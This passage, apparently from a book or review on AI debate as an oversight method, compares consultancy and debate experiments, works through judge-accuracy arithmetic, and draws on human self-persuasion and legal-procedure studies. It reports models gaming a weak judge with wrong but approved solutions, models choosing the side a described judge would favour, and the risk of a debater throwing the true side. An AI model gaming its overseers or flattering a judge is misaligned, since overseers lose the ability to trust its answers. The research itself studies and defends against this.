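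This is hard for people to do because they can't easily forget that an adviser is usually right. The researcher who defended random sides suggested concentrating supervision on the kinds of question where the adviser makes mistakes. That would bring the odds that the adviser is right closer to even, much as assigning sides by lot does, without telling anyone to defend a falsehood.

### Right and wrong choices in nine tasks

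The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues was the first to compare open consultancy with open debate. In open debate, one debater chooses a side and the other has to oppose it. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each: three with a source text that the judge couldn't see, five closed ones and one with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the advisers and debaters. Four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, judged the text-only tasks. The arguments normally ran for three rounds. With assigned sides, debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy.

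When the adviser chose which side to argue, right and wrong choices convinced the judge about equally. Accuracy was therefore high when the adviser was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, the judge followed the adviser's choice less often, rejecting many more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones.

Whether that trade improves accuracy depends on how often the model chooses well. Let $m$ be the share of its choices that are right, $s$ the share of right choices that the judge accepts, and $t$ the share of wrong choices that she rejects. Then

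$$\text{judge accuracy} = m\,s + (1-m)\,t.$$

On the closed tasks $m$ was 0.84, so a one-point change in $s$ affects accuracy 5.25 times as much as a one-point change in $t$. As an invented example, suppose a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 95 percent of the adviser's right choices and catches 10 percent of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is 81.4 percent. If adding an opponent changes those figures to 85 and 45 percent, she catches 4.5 times as many of the adviser's mistakes, but her accuracy falls to 78.6 percent.

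The same arithmetic may help explain the overall scores. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the tasks with a source text, where the model chose the right answer most often and a judge who doubted it was most likely to be wrong. On the closed and image tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

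A judge whose verdicts train a model has reason to give wrong choices more weight than the accuracy score gives them. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Kenton and colleagues similarly concluded that open debate was less likely to amplify a model's mistakes.

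Kenton and colleagues reconstructed the choices from transcripts of debates with assigned sides, which is an important limit of the study. Open debate was therefore bound to have almost the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate. An adviser trained in Roger's way would also pick the answer it could argue for most persuasively, and the study can't show whether the model would give the same answer when asked directly.

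The first version of the analysis mistakenly used the judge's answers to work out which side the adviser would have chosen. Kenton and colleagues found the error after Roger remarked that a weak judge would apparently have scored higher by trusting the adviser. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the adviser, which is how they would score if they always trusted it.

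### Experiments with advisers who really choose

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested free choice more directly by giving people an AI adviser that chose its own answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who could question it scored 69 percent, six points lower than if they had always accepted its answer. Others also saw short arguments the model had written for both answers, and they scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

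In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. The freelancers got 74 percent right, or 73 percent when the model also gave them a list of research suggestions. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

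Participants in this study had a search engine and, in one group, advice from the model they were checking. They had no opponent to point out the adviser's mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about full debate. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser, and they urged researchers to use open consultancy as a baseline.

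When models act as judges, debate has outperformed a lone adviser. Elasky and colleagues compared an adviser that wrote and defended its own solution with the same adviser facing a critic that was free to agree. On three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of right answers the judge rejected. In the 2024 study, catching more wrong choices had meant rejecting some right ones, possibly because the second debater had to attack right answers too, although the models and tasks also differed. On Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not match the critic's results, so the benefit there didn't come just from more computing or more argument.

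In 2026 Kenton and colleagues tested the premise that training an adviser to persuade leads it to the truth. They trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems that would win a weaker judge's approval, with no opponent. This is close to open consultancy, except that the model could give any answer instead of choosing between two. The model's accuracy rose from just under 67 percent to a peak of about 73 percent, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising.

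In Roger's terms, $c_c$ was above $c_i$ for the arguments the model could produce early in training, but the model later found wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The premise therefore has to hold for the best false arguments training can discover, which may be much better than the ones the adviser started with. Debate raised the peak by about two points and kept the judge reliable for longer, but only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's replies.

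### Is consultancy by lot too easy to beat?

If the usual baseline is artificially weak, experiments that compare debate with it make debate look better than it is. Some of the weakness follows from arithmetic. When half of an adviser's sides are wrong, a judge who agrees with the adviser more than half the time must be making mistakes. If her rate of agreement is $w$, and $w$ is at least one half, her accuracy can be no higher than

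$$1.5 - w.$$

Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, before they retrained it as a judge, agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time. A judge that agrees this often can't score above 78 percent, however good the arguments are. Khan and colleagues found that a version of the same model agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, which limits accuracy to below 60 percent. A debate has no such ceiling, because the two debaters defend opposing answers and the judge can't agree with both.

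Arnesen and colleagues reduced this handicap by retraining the judge on people's verdicts, so that it treated a lone adviser as equally likely to be right or wrong. They then built two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scored a case for each answer separately and the experimenters combined the scores. In double consultancy, the judge read both cases together, but neither adviser had seen the other's.

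| What the judge heard | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser with a random side | 68% |
| Two advisers, scored separately | 72% |
| Two advisers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat the usual baseline by nine points. Seven of those came from hearing a case for each answer, and only two from the debaters being able to reply to each other or having trained against an opponent. So the objection is largely right about the usual comparison, which mostly measures the benefit of hearing two sides instead of one and is much weaker evidence on whether arguing helps.

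Debate doesn't always beat a weak baseline, either. When Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of people, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, with no significant difference.

The baseline is still useful for the purpose Michael and colleagues gave it. A judge who agrees with 90 percent of what an adviser tells her is bad at judging advisers who may be lying, and assigning sides at random exposes this. Roger came to accept random sides as a "debugging baseline", useful for working out how debate works but not for deciding whether to use it.

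The fairer test for that decision uses an adviser who is free to choose a side, and the results depend on how researchers score it. Averaging the judge's scores on right and wrong answers, as Elasky and colleagues do, serves the same purpose as assigning sides by lot, without making anyone defend a falsehood. But this average measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, so anyone who only wants the right answer as often as possible would also need to compare the result with simply trusting the adviser.

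### Reading a verdict when most claims are false

Half of the claims are true in a test set with one right and one wrong answer for every question. The share may be very different in practice. If someone uses debate to check tips about fraud or proposed cures for a disease, most of the claims may be false.

Quanta Magazine reports that model judges were right 76 percent of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, and 54 percent of the time without a debate. If a judge is right 76 percent of the time on both true and false claims, and only 10 percent of the claims she hears are true, then out of 1,000 claims she upholds 76 of the 100 true ones and 216 of the 900 false ones. About 26 percent of the 292 claims she upholds are true.

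Bayes' rule gives the same result for any figures. If $b$ is the share of claims that are true before the debate, $s$ the share of true claims that the judge upholds and $t$ the share of false claims that she rejects, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{the claim wins}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)(1-t)}.$$

A win raises the probability that such a claim is true from 10 to 26 percent, and a loss lowers it to about 3 percent. A win may be enough to justify a closer look, but the claim is still probably false. If half of the claims had been true, a win would have raised the probability from 50 to 76 percent.

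The judge in this example is still right 76 percent of the time, because the error rate is the same for true and false claims. But rejecting every claim without listening would now give the right answer 90 percent of the time. If accuracy is the only aim, that is better than holding the debate, even though the judge's score looked good on a balanced test.

When the errors are unequal, the accuracy itself changes. Take two judges who both score 76 percent on a balanced test. The first is easily persuaded, and upholds 92 percent of true claims but rejects only 60 percent of false ones. The second is sceptical, with 60 and 92 percent. If 10 percent of claims are true, their results come apart:

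| Judge | Accuracy on a balanced test | Accuracy when 10% of claims are true | Chance that a winning claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded | 76% | 63% | 20% |
| Equally good on both | 76% | 76% | 26% |
| Sceptical | 76% | 89% | 45% |

To decide how far to trust a verdict, people therefore need to know how accurate the judge is on true claims and on false ones, and roughly how many of the claims are true. A single accuracy figure from a balanced test provides neither.

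The judges in these experiments had good reason to start near 50 percent, but a judge who knows that most claims are false may demand more from the proponent. If the organisers then apply Bayes' rule to her verdict, they count the rarity of true claims twice. To avoid this, she should either judge only the arguments and leave the starting odds to the organisers, or state a probability that already includes those odds.

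When most claims are true, forced opposition can lead a judge to reject more true claims than false ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true and an opponent must attack all 1,000. A judge who is right 76 percent of the time rejects 216 true claims and 76 false ones. If the organiser discards every losing claim, about three quarters of the discarded claims are true.

The same calculation shows what to do when the proponent chose the side freely. Suppose the proponent chooses correctly 84 percent of the time, as Gemini Pro 1.5 did on the closed tasks, and the judge is right 76 percent of the time regardless of whether the choice was good. When the judge rules against the proponent, the chance that the proponent was right anyway is

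$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.24}{0.84 \times 0.24 + 0.16 \times 0.76} \approx 62\%.$$

The organisers should then keep the proponent's answer even though it lost. The case for keeping it is even stronger if the proponent errs mostly on hard questions, where the judge also struggles. The chance rises to 68 percent with a judge who catches only 60 percent of the wrong choices.

When a person or model freely chooses between two answers, a judge's verdict should overturn that choice only if the judge is right more often than the chooser. This assumes the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong choices. A judge much weaker than the debaters will rarely be more accurate than the chooser. Roger's method avoids this problem by using the judge's opinion only to train the adviser, and then taking the adviser's answer.

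## Arguing for a side one does not believe

Drawing lots hides which answer the debaters prefer, but their preferences may still show in how well they argue. If the board orders the bookkeeper to attack accounts she thinks are correct, she may do it half-heartedly, and the board member may notice. Noticing helps the board member if the bookkeeper is right about the accounts, but if she is wrong, her weak attack makes a wrong total look correct.

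Defending a false claim is different from defending a claim one believes to be false. Anyone defending a false claim has to argue against the facts, but only a debater who disbelieves her own case has to hide what she thinks. An accountant who forgot to include a van repair defends a false total in good faith. A bookkeeper who wrongly suspects that a roofer forged an invoice, but has to defend it anyway, argues for the truth against her own belief.

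Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that earlier debate experiments did not distinguish defending a wrong answer from defending an answer one does not believe. Those experiments used questions with an answer key and treated the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. But a debater who believes the wrong answer may defend it as well as her opponent defends the right one.

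Signs of belief can at most tell a judge which answer the debaters believe, which is the information that assigning sides by lot removed. To do better than the debaters' own opinion, she has to learn something from their arguments.

### The advantage of the right answer

Two studies from 2024 measured how much it helps a debater to have the right answer. Both used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare people who may never have played each other. Each debater gets a number, and the difference between two debaters' numbers predicts who will win. If their ratings are $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first debater's chance of winning is

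$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Debaters with equal ratings each win half the time. A debater rated 100 points higher than the opponent wins 64 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91 percent.

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four language models and gave each debater two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Some debaters wrote several drafts and submitted the one that another model found most persuasive, and some revised their drafts after criticism. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

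Kenton and colleagues ran a similar tournament in 2024 with five debaters and a wider range of questions, using only opening arguments. All five debaters did better when arguing for the right answer. This advantage was clearest on the closed questions, but on those it didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

A judge can often work out the answer to a closed question without help. If she already leans towards the right answer, the debater defending it has an advantage however well he argues. The gap in ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that debaters find falsehoods hard to defend, since it also reflects what the judge knew beforehand.

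Another comparison by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to testing whether belief matters. When lone advisers defended wrong answers, judges were less accurate if the model would have given that wrong answer itself. This may be because sincere advisers are more convincing, but Kenton and colleagues suggest it could be because the questions the model got wrong were probably harder than average. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

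### Swapping the sides

A debater may win because she is good at arguing or because she has the easier side. Having the same two debaters swap sides makes it possible to tell these apart. Let $p$ be the probability that the true side wins. A simple model, with the same form as the Elo formula, is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = d + c.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the true side wins, which is zero when $p$ is one half. The skill difference $d$ is positive if the better debater has the true side and negative if the worse one does. The claim's strength, $c$, is how far the judge would favour the true side if the debaters were equally good.

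Suppose the skill difference is 0.5 and the strength is 0.4. When the better debater has the true side, the log-odds are $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$, and the true side wins 71 percent of the time. After the debaters swap sides, the log-odds are $-0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$, and the true side wins 48 percent of the time. A researcher who ran only the second debate might conclude that the true side tends to lose.

Averaging the two scores, 0.9 and −0.1, removes the effect of skill and gives 0.4 as the strength of the claim. At that strength, the true side would win 60 percent of debates between equally skilled debaters. Half the difference between the two scores is 0.5, which is the difference in skill. Khan and colleagues had debaters swap sides to compare their skill.

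Averaging the percentages instead of the log-odds gives nearly the same result here, 59 percent. But if the skill difference were 2, the true side would win 92 percent of the time before the swap and 17 percent after it. Those percentages average 54 percent, while the average log-odds are still 0.4, which corresponds to 60 percent.

In the model, skill matters equally on both sides. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that it matters more on the correct side, because the best debaters gained the most from having the right answer. The model also leaves out any reluctance to argue for something one disbelieves.

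To include that reluctance, let $h$ be the handicap of arguing against one's own belief. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled and believe the same thing, so one copy always has the handicap. The log-odds that the true side wins are

$$c + h \;\text{ if the model's belief is right,} \qquad c - h \;\text{ if it is wrong.}$$

Swapping the copies doesn't remove the handicap $h$, because it affects whichever copy defends the disbelieved answer. With made-up values of 0.4 for strength and 0.6 for the handicap, the true side wins 73 percent of the time when the model's belief is right and 45 percent when it is wrong. The handicap therefore helps the judge on questions the model would have answered correctly anyway, but misleads her on the ones it gets wrong, where the organisers most need the debate.

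### Moral dilemmas and measured beliefs

Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' beliefs before any debate. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. A "belief" in this study is therefore just a stable answer, and Carro and colleagues accept that this is a fairly weak measure.

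Each model debated every other model on all 145 questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Carro and colleagues then rated each model as two players, one arguing for the side it believed and one arguing against it. All four models had higher Elo ratings on the side they believed, both when the debaters wrote at the same time and when they took turns, which favoured the second speaker. The models also won more often on the side they believed when they argued as lone advisers.

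GPT-5-chat rated all four models' arguments against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant than their arguments for those beliefs. Carro and colleagues showed it pairs of arguments that the same model had written about the same question, one for each side, without identifying the model or the side it believed. The arguments against the model's belief also tended to cite more evidence and to attack the opponent more.

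The models won less often with arguments that looked better. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which can be mistaken for good arguments. They add that this idea about lying comes from research on people and may not apply to AI.

The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly chose the same side when it judged the same question repeatedly with different models arguing. On average, it chose that side in 77.7 percent of judgements with a lone adviser, 84.5 percent when debaters wrote at the same time and 85.9 percent when they took turns. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

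If the judge and the debaters share an opinion, the debater who defends it tends to win without arguing better. In one of the dilemmas, a personal trainer has to decide whether to claim more certifications than she has. A model arguing that she should has a hard case, and may need more evidence to make it look respectable. The ratings of believed and disbelieved sides don't separate these effects from a real difference in how models argue.

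The log-odds formula suggests a way to separate the handicap $h$ from the strength of the side being argued. There is no true side here, so we read $c$ as the strength of one chosen side. When both debaters believe that side, holding the debate twice with the sides swapped and averaging the log-odds gives $c + h$. When the debaters believe opposite sides, both argue for what they believe in one debate and against it in the other, so the handicap cancels and the average is $c$. If the claims are equally strong in both groups, subtracting the second average from the first leaves $h$.

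The questions have no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues couldn't measure judge accuracy. Even a clean estimate of $h$ from these questions therefore wouldn't show whether the handicap helps judges reach the truth.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether models choose to defend what they believe. They described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to argue. For the dilemma in which a model had put duty first, for instance, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would like, but rarely switched when the description was left out. In open debate and open consultancy, a model's chosen side may therefore reflect its guess about the judge, so organisers who want its own opinion should ask for it separately.

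### A debater who is willing to lie

The debaters in all of these experiments were models whose developers had trained them to be honest. Such a model may defend a falsehood badly, for example by admitting a weakness or declining to make up details. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that honesty training may hamper a debater assigned the wrong answer, and suggested repeating their experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Khan and colleagues wrote that their models had a "propensity for honesty" and that it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

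In the formula, honesty training makes $h$ larger. If the model in the invented example believes the right answer 84 percent of the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$0.84 \times 73\% + 0.16 \times 45\% \approx 69\%.$$

If a debater argues equally well for what it believes and what it doesn't, $h$ is zero and the judge's accuracy is 60 percent. A test with honest models would overstate the judge's accuracy against such a debater by nine percentage points. Accuracy could fall below 60 percent if one model plays both sides and is trying to make the false answer win, because it can also deliberately argue badly for the true one.

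Selecting for persuasiveness may reduce the handicap. When Khan and colleagues had lone advisers write many drafts and submit the most persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The researchers suggest that honesty training had left the models poor at defending wrong answers, and that choosing among many drafts gave them a chance to find deceptive approaches. In debates, selection instead increased the right answer's advantage, perhaps because an opponent could challenge the deceptive arguments.

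When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, the rewards overrode prompts meant to make a model misaligned. This is encouraging, but a model following a bad prompt may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

### Coming to believe one's own side

People who argue for a side they drew by lot may come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating tournaments, in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London, the last two held online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries. In each round they learned the topic and which side they had to argue, then had 15 minutes to prepare without doing research. Because chance decided the sides, any difference in opinion between the two groups after preparing, beyond random variation, must have come from the assignment.

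The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after they prepared for each debate, and after the debate, which lasted about an hour. They asked how likely certain factual statements were to be true, each of which would help one side if true. For a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement gave the share of people in the UK who thought the Schengen Area did the country more harm than good. The researchers also asked how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the topic in other rooms. Leaving out the debater's own room meant that the question measured confidence in that side's case, not in her own ability. Debaters could win money for accurate answers.

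| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |

Fifteen minutes of preparation produced both gaps, and they remained after an hour of hearing the other side. The changes between the two surveys were too small to distinguish from chance. In the online tournaments, the average number of arguments debaters could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they were listening.

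The two sides differed more in their factual beliefs than left-leaning and right-leaning debaters did, at 4.6 points. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points for experienced debaters and 10 for the others, but experience made no such difference to confidence in the side's case. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about all the topics again on the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 percent of its size just after the debates.

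Part of the cause seems to be how people prepare. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they seem not to have corrected enough for having searched harder on their own side. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 percent of the effect on confidence, so other causes explain much of the effect.

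These shifts are modest, averaging about a fifth of the size of those in earlier laboratory experiments. Having to defend a claim won't convince a debater who thinks it is 20 percent likely to be true. But self-persuasion would reduce $h$ slightly, since a debater who half believes her case has less to hide. There is weak evidence that belief also makes a debater more convincing. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side got slightly higher scores from the tournament's adjudicators, although the result was marginally significant.

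Organisers sometimes want to know what the debaters themselves think, perhaps to compare it with the verdict. They should ask before drawing lots for sides, because by the end of the debate each debater's answer depends partly on the side they were assigned.

### Experts hired by one side

Unlike a debater, who knows that her job is to argue for one side, an expert witness is supposed to give the same opinion whoever hires her. Lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them, so disagreement between the two sides' experts in a real trial doesn't show that being hired changed anyone's opinion. An experiment can rule out such selection by assigning experts to sides at random.

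Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files on sexual offenders. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. A press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, describes the deception. The experts attended a two-day workshop on tests that estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. In return, they agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later they met a real attorney and scored the files, not knowing that everyone had the same four files.

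Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the groups' average scores for an offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the higher-scoring side would have given that offender a higher score than about 80 percent of the experts on the other side did. The other gaps were smaller, and not every expert was biased.

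Nobody had asked these experts to argue for a side. They were filling in standard tests, and their scores would have looked like neutral measurements in court. A judge can allow for bias when she knows a debater has to defend one side, but she may not think to do the same with an expert's number. If the accounts in the ledger example depended on the value of the company's stock, the board would do better to appoint the valuer itself than to let the accountant and the bookkeeper each hire one.

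### Models that expect to win

Language models also become more confident as they argue for an assigned side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions between ten models. After writing each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9 percent after the opening speeches to 83.3 percent after the final ones. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of 75 percent or more, although only one could win.

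Prasad and Nguyen found that models that knew their opponent, an identical copy, was equally capable still raised their average estimate of their chance of winning from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the models were told that their chance was exactly 50 percent, their average estimate started at 50 percent and rose to 57.1 percent.

This resembles self-persuasion but isn't good evidence of it. The models estimated their own chance of winning, so they may have overrated their debating skill without changing their view of the policy. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about debates in other rooms. Researchers could ask models the same question and compare their answers with those of a model that had read the debate without taking part.

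If arguing for a side does change what a model says it believes, the organisers can ask a copy of the model that hasn't seen the debate, which they can't do with a person. This works only if nobody has trained the model on its own debates.

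## How assigned advocates gather evidence

The bookkeeper in the ledger example already had every entry and only had to decide which one to challenge. In many disputes, somebody first has to find the evidence, and few people will spend weeks tracing witnesses or reading archives without a reason. English and American courts traditionally use an *adversarial* procedure, in which each party looks for evidence that helps its own case. Courts in continental Europe traditionally use an *inquisitorial* procedure, in which a judge or another neutral official investigates both sides.

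### Why two partisans can cost less than one investigator

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. If the council sees evidence for only one of the changes, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or for neither, it leaves the road as it is.

Looking for either kind of evidence costs a researcher £240 in time and effort. There is a 50 percent chance that the evidence exists and an 80 percent chance that a search finds it if it does, so each search succeeds 40 percent of the time. The council can't observe how hard anyone looked, and it can't write an enforceable contract that pays for good evidence. It can only base pay on its decision about the road.

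The numbers are invented, but the model comes from Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, give a compact version of it. Let $K$ be the cost of a search and $x$ its chance of success. The council hires one advocate for widening and another for closing, and pays each only if it makes the change she argued for. For the first advocate to be paid, her search must succeed and her rival's must fail, which has probability $x(1-x)$. The smallest reward that makes her search worthwhile is

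$$\frac{K}{x(1-x)} = \frac{£240}{0.4 \times 0.6} = £1{,}000.$$

She collects it 24 percent of the time, so the council pays her £240 on average, equal to the cost of her search. The two advocates together cost £480.

Now suppose the council hires one investigator to do both searches and offers her £1,000 if it makes either change. If she does both, exactly one succeeds 48 percent of the time, so she earns £480 on average and spends £480. If she does only one, she earns £400 and spends £240. She therefore stops after one search, because a second success would cancel the first and leave her with nothing. To make two searches as attractive as one, the council has to offer

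$$\frac{K}{x(1-2x)} = \frac{£240}{0.4 \times 0.2} = £3{,}000,$$

and its average bill rises to £1,440. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward would work, since a second search would not make a change any more likely. Paying her when the road stays as it is doesn't help either, because she could then earn the money by doing nothing.

*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) reports the same problem in a laboratory experiment, in which 474 participants played salespeople who could promote one or two products. When the products competed, one salesperson responsible for both promoted both less often than two salespeople with one product each. This supports the reasoning about incentives, although the participants were not looking for evidence.

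The advocates' advantage depends on how the council can pay. If it could pay £600 for each genuine piece of evidence, a single investigator would do both searches for an average of £480, the same as the two advocates. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) also considered contracts that depend on the information provided, and found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. In debate, the judge's verdict determines the rewards, so debaters are in the same position as the council's advocates.

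Timing can also weaken the incentive to search. If the advocate for widening finds her evidence early, her rival can no longer get the road closed. He can at most keep it as it is, which earns him nothing. Beniers and colleagues suggest having the advocates search in turn, so that the council can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first one found. If she found evidence, he gets £600 for restoring the status quo, and if she didn't, £600 for getting the road closed. Either way he expects £240, enough to cover his search. But searching in turn takes longer or leaves each advocate less time.

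### Evidence that a party can hide

This version of the model assumes that nobody can hide or forge evidence. If advocates could hide evidence, the advocate for widening the road would hide any she found for closing it. A rival who was also searching would have an 80 percent chance of finding that evidence himself, so the council would miss it one time in five. If the evidence were in files that only she could open, the council would never see it, even with a second advocate.

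A single investigator is similarly tempted to hide evidence. Both of her searches succeed 16 percent of the time, and she can then earn her reward by hiding either result, with no rival looking for what she left out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who already have the evidence and can hide it but can't falsify it. They found that a judge who understands the parties' motives and knows enough about the subject may not need competition between them. Suppose an accountant has an inspector's rating of his accounts, from 1 to 10, and the judge knows he has it. If the rating is a 10, he will show it. If he shows nothing, the judge can infer that the rating is at most 9, so an accountant with a 9 will show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating, so the judge can conclude that an accountant who shows nothing has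 a 1.

An unsophisticated judge believes what she sees and draws no conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties does not generally inform her fully, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of the condition is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. If the bookkeeper also has a copy of the rating, she will show it if it is a 3, and the accountant will show it if it is an 8. The condition fails if the rating would embarrass them both.

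This is encouraging for debate, because when the debaters' payoffs add up to one, one of them has a reason to reveal any fact that would move the judge. The hidden-evidence experiments also fit the assumptions well, since both debaters could read the whole story and software marked the genuine quotations. But if an AI model is defending its own work and only that model knows about a flaw, its opponent can't reveal it.

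*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2020) models two parties who can distort their testimony at a cost. In the model, the two never both testify. A party testifies and exaggerates when the evidence strongly favours it, and both stay silent when the evidence is close to what the judge already expected.

### What a judge can learn from silence

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares a judge who hears two parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure did better even when the investigating judge was, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage came from the *burden of proof*, the rule that decides who loses when neither party proves its case.

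In a simplified example, a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, there is a 90 percent chance that the accountant has a document proving it. If it is false, the chance that the bookkeeper has a document disproving it is only 30 percent. When neither produces a document, the claim is probably false, because the accountant would usually have had proof. The judge should therefore put the burden of proof on the accountant and reject the claim unless he produces a document. She then judges 90 percent of true claims and all false ones correctly, or 95 percent of claims overall.

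A neutral investigator who is equally well informed on average would discover the truth 60 percent of the time. She would have to guess the rest of the time and would guess correctly half the time, so she would be right in 80 percent of cases.

The judge who hears two parties needs to know which of them is more likely to have proof. If she puts the burden on the bookkeeper instead, she is right about all true claims but only 30 percent of false ones, and her accuracy drops to 65 percent. In this example, the adversarial procedure also loses its advantage if each party has a 60 percent chance of having proof. The discussion-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), also argues that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of improvements in the arbitrator's information.

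In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) tested Shin's prediction that adversarial and inquisitorial procedures differ in how they treat disputes where the decisive facts never come out. For debate, the prediction implies that a judge should notice what kind of support is missing. If an opponent had full access to the records and still cites no document, the judge can learn something from that, even if the opponent was ordered to object.

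### The best evidence from each side

A judge who hears two advocates sees mostly each side's most favourable evidence. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) modelled an adversarial judge who compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, and an inquisitor who averages a sample of evidence. Neither procedure was always better, because the inquisitor is neutral but knows less than the parties.

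Comparing extremes is risky when one side can search more than the other. Suppose a company and a tax office disagree about the value of a warehouse. Each valuation may be wrong by up to £10,000 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the company commissions $n$ valuations and shows only the highest, that one will on average be too high by

$$£10{,}000 \times \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

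If each side pays for four valuations, on average the company's figure is £6,000 too high and the tax office's is £6,000 too low, so the midpoint is about right. If the company pays for nine and the tax office for one, on average the company's figure is £8,000 too high and the tax office's is right, so the midpoint is £4,000 too high. A judge who knew about the nine valuations could correct for this, but she sees only one from each side.

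Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, model criminal trials and find that the adversarial procedure reaches any given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, which can produce large inequalities. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the state controls all the spending.

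### Law students buying facts

American lawyers have long argued that partisan attorneys find more of the relevant facts than neutral ones. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students. The students acted as attorneys in the case of a man who had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down in a tavern. The only issue was whether the stabbing was justified self-defence.

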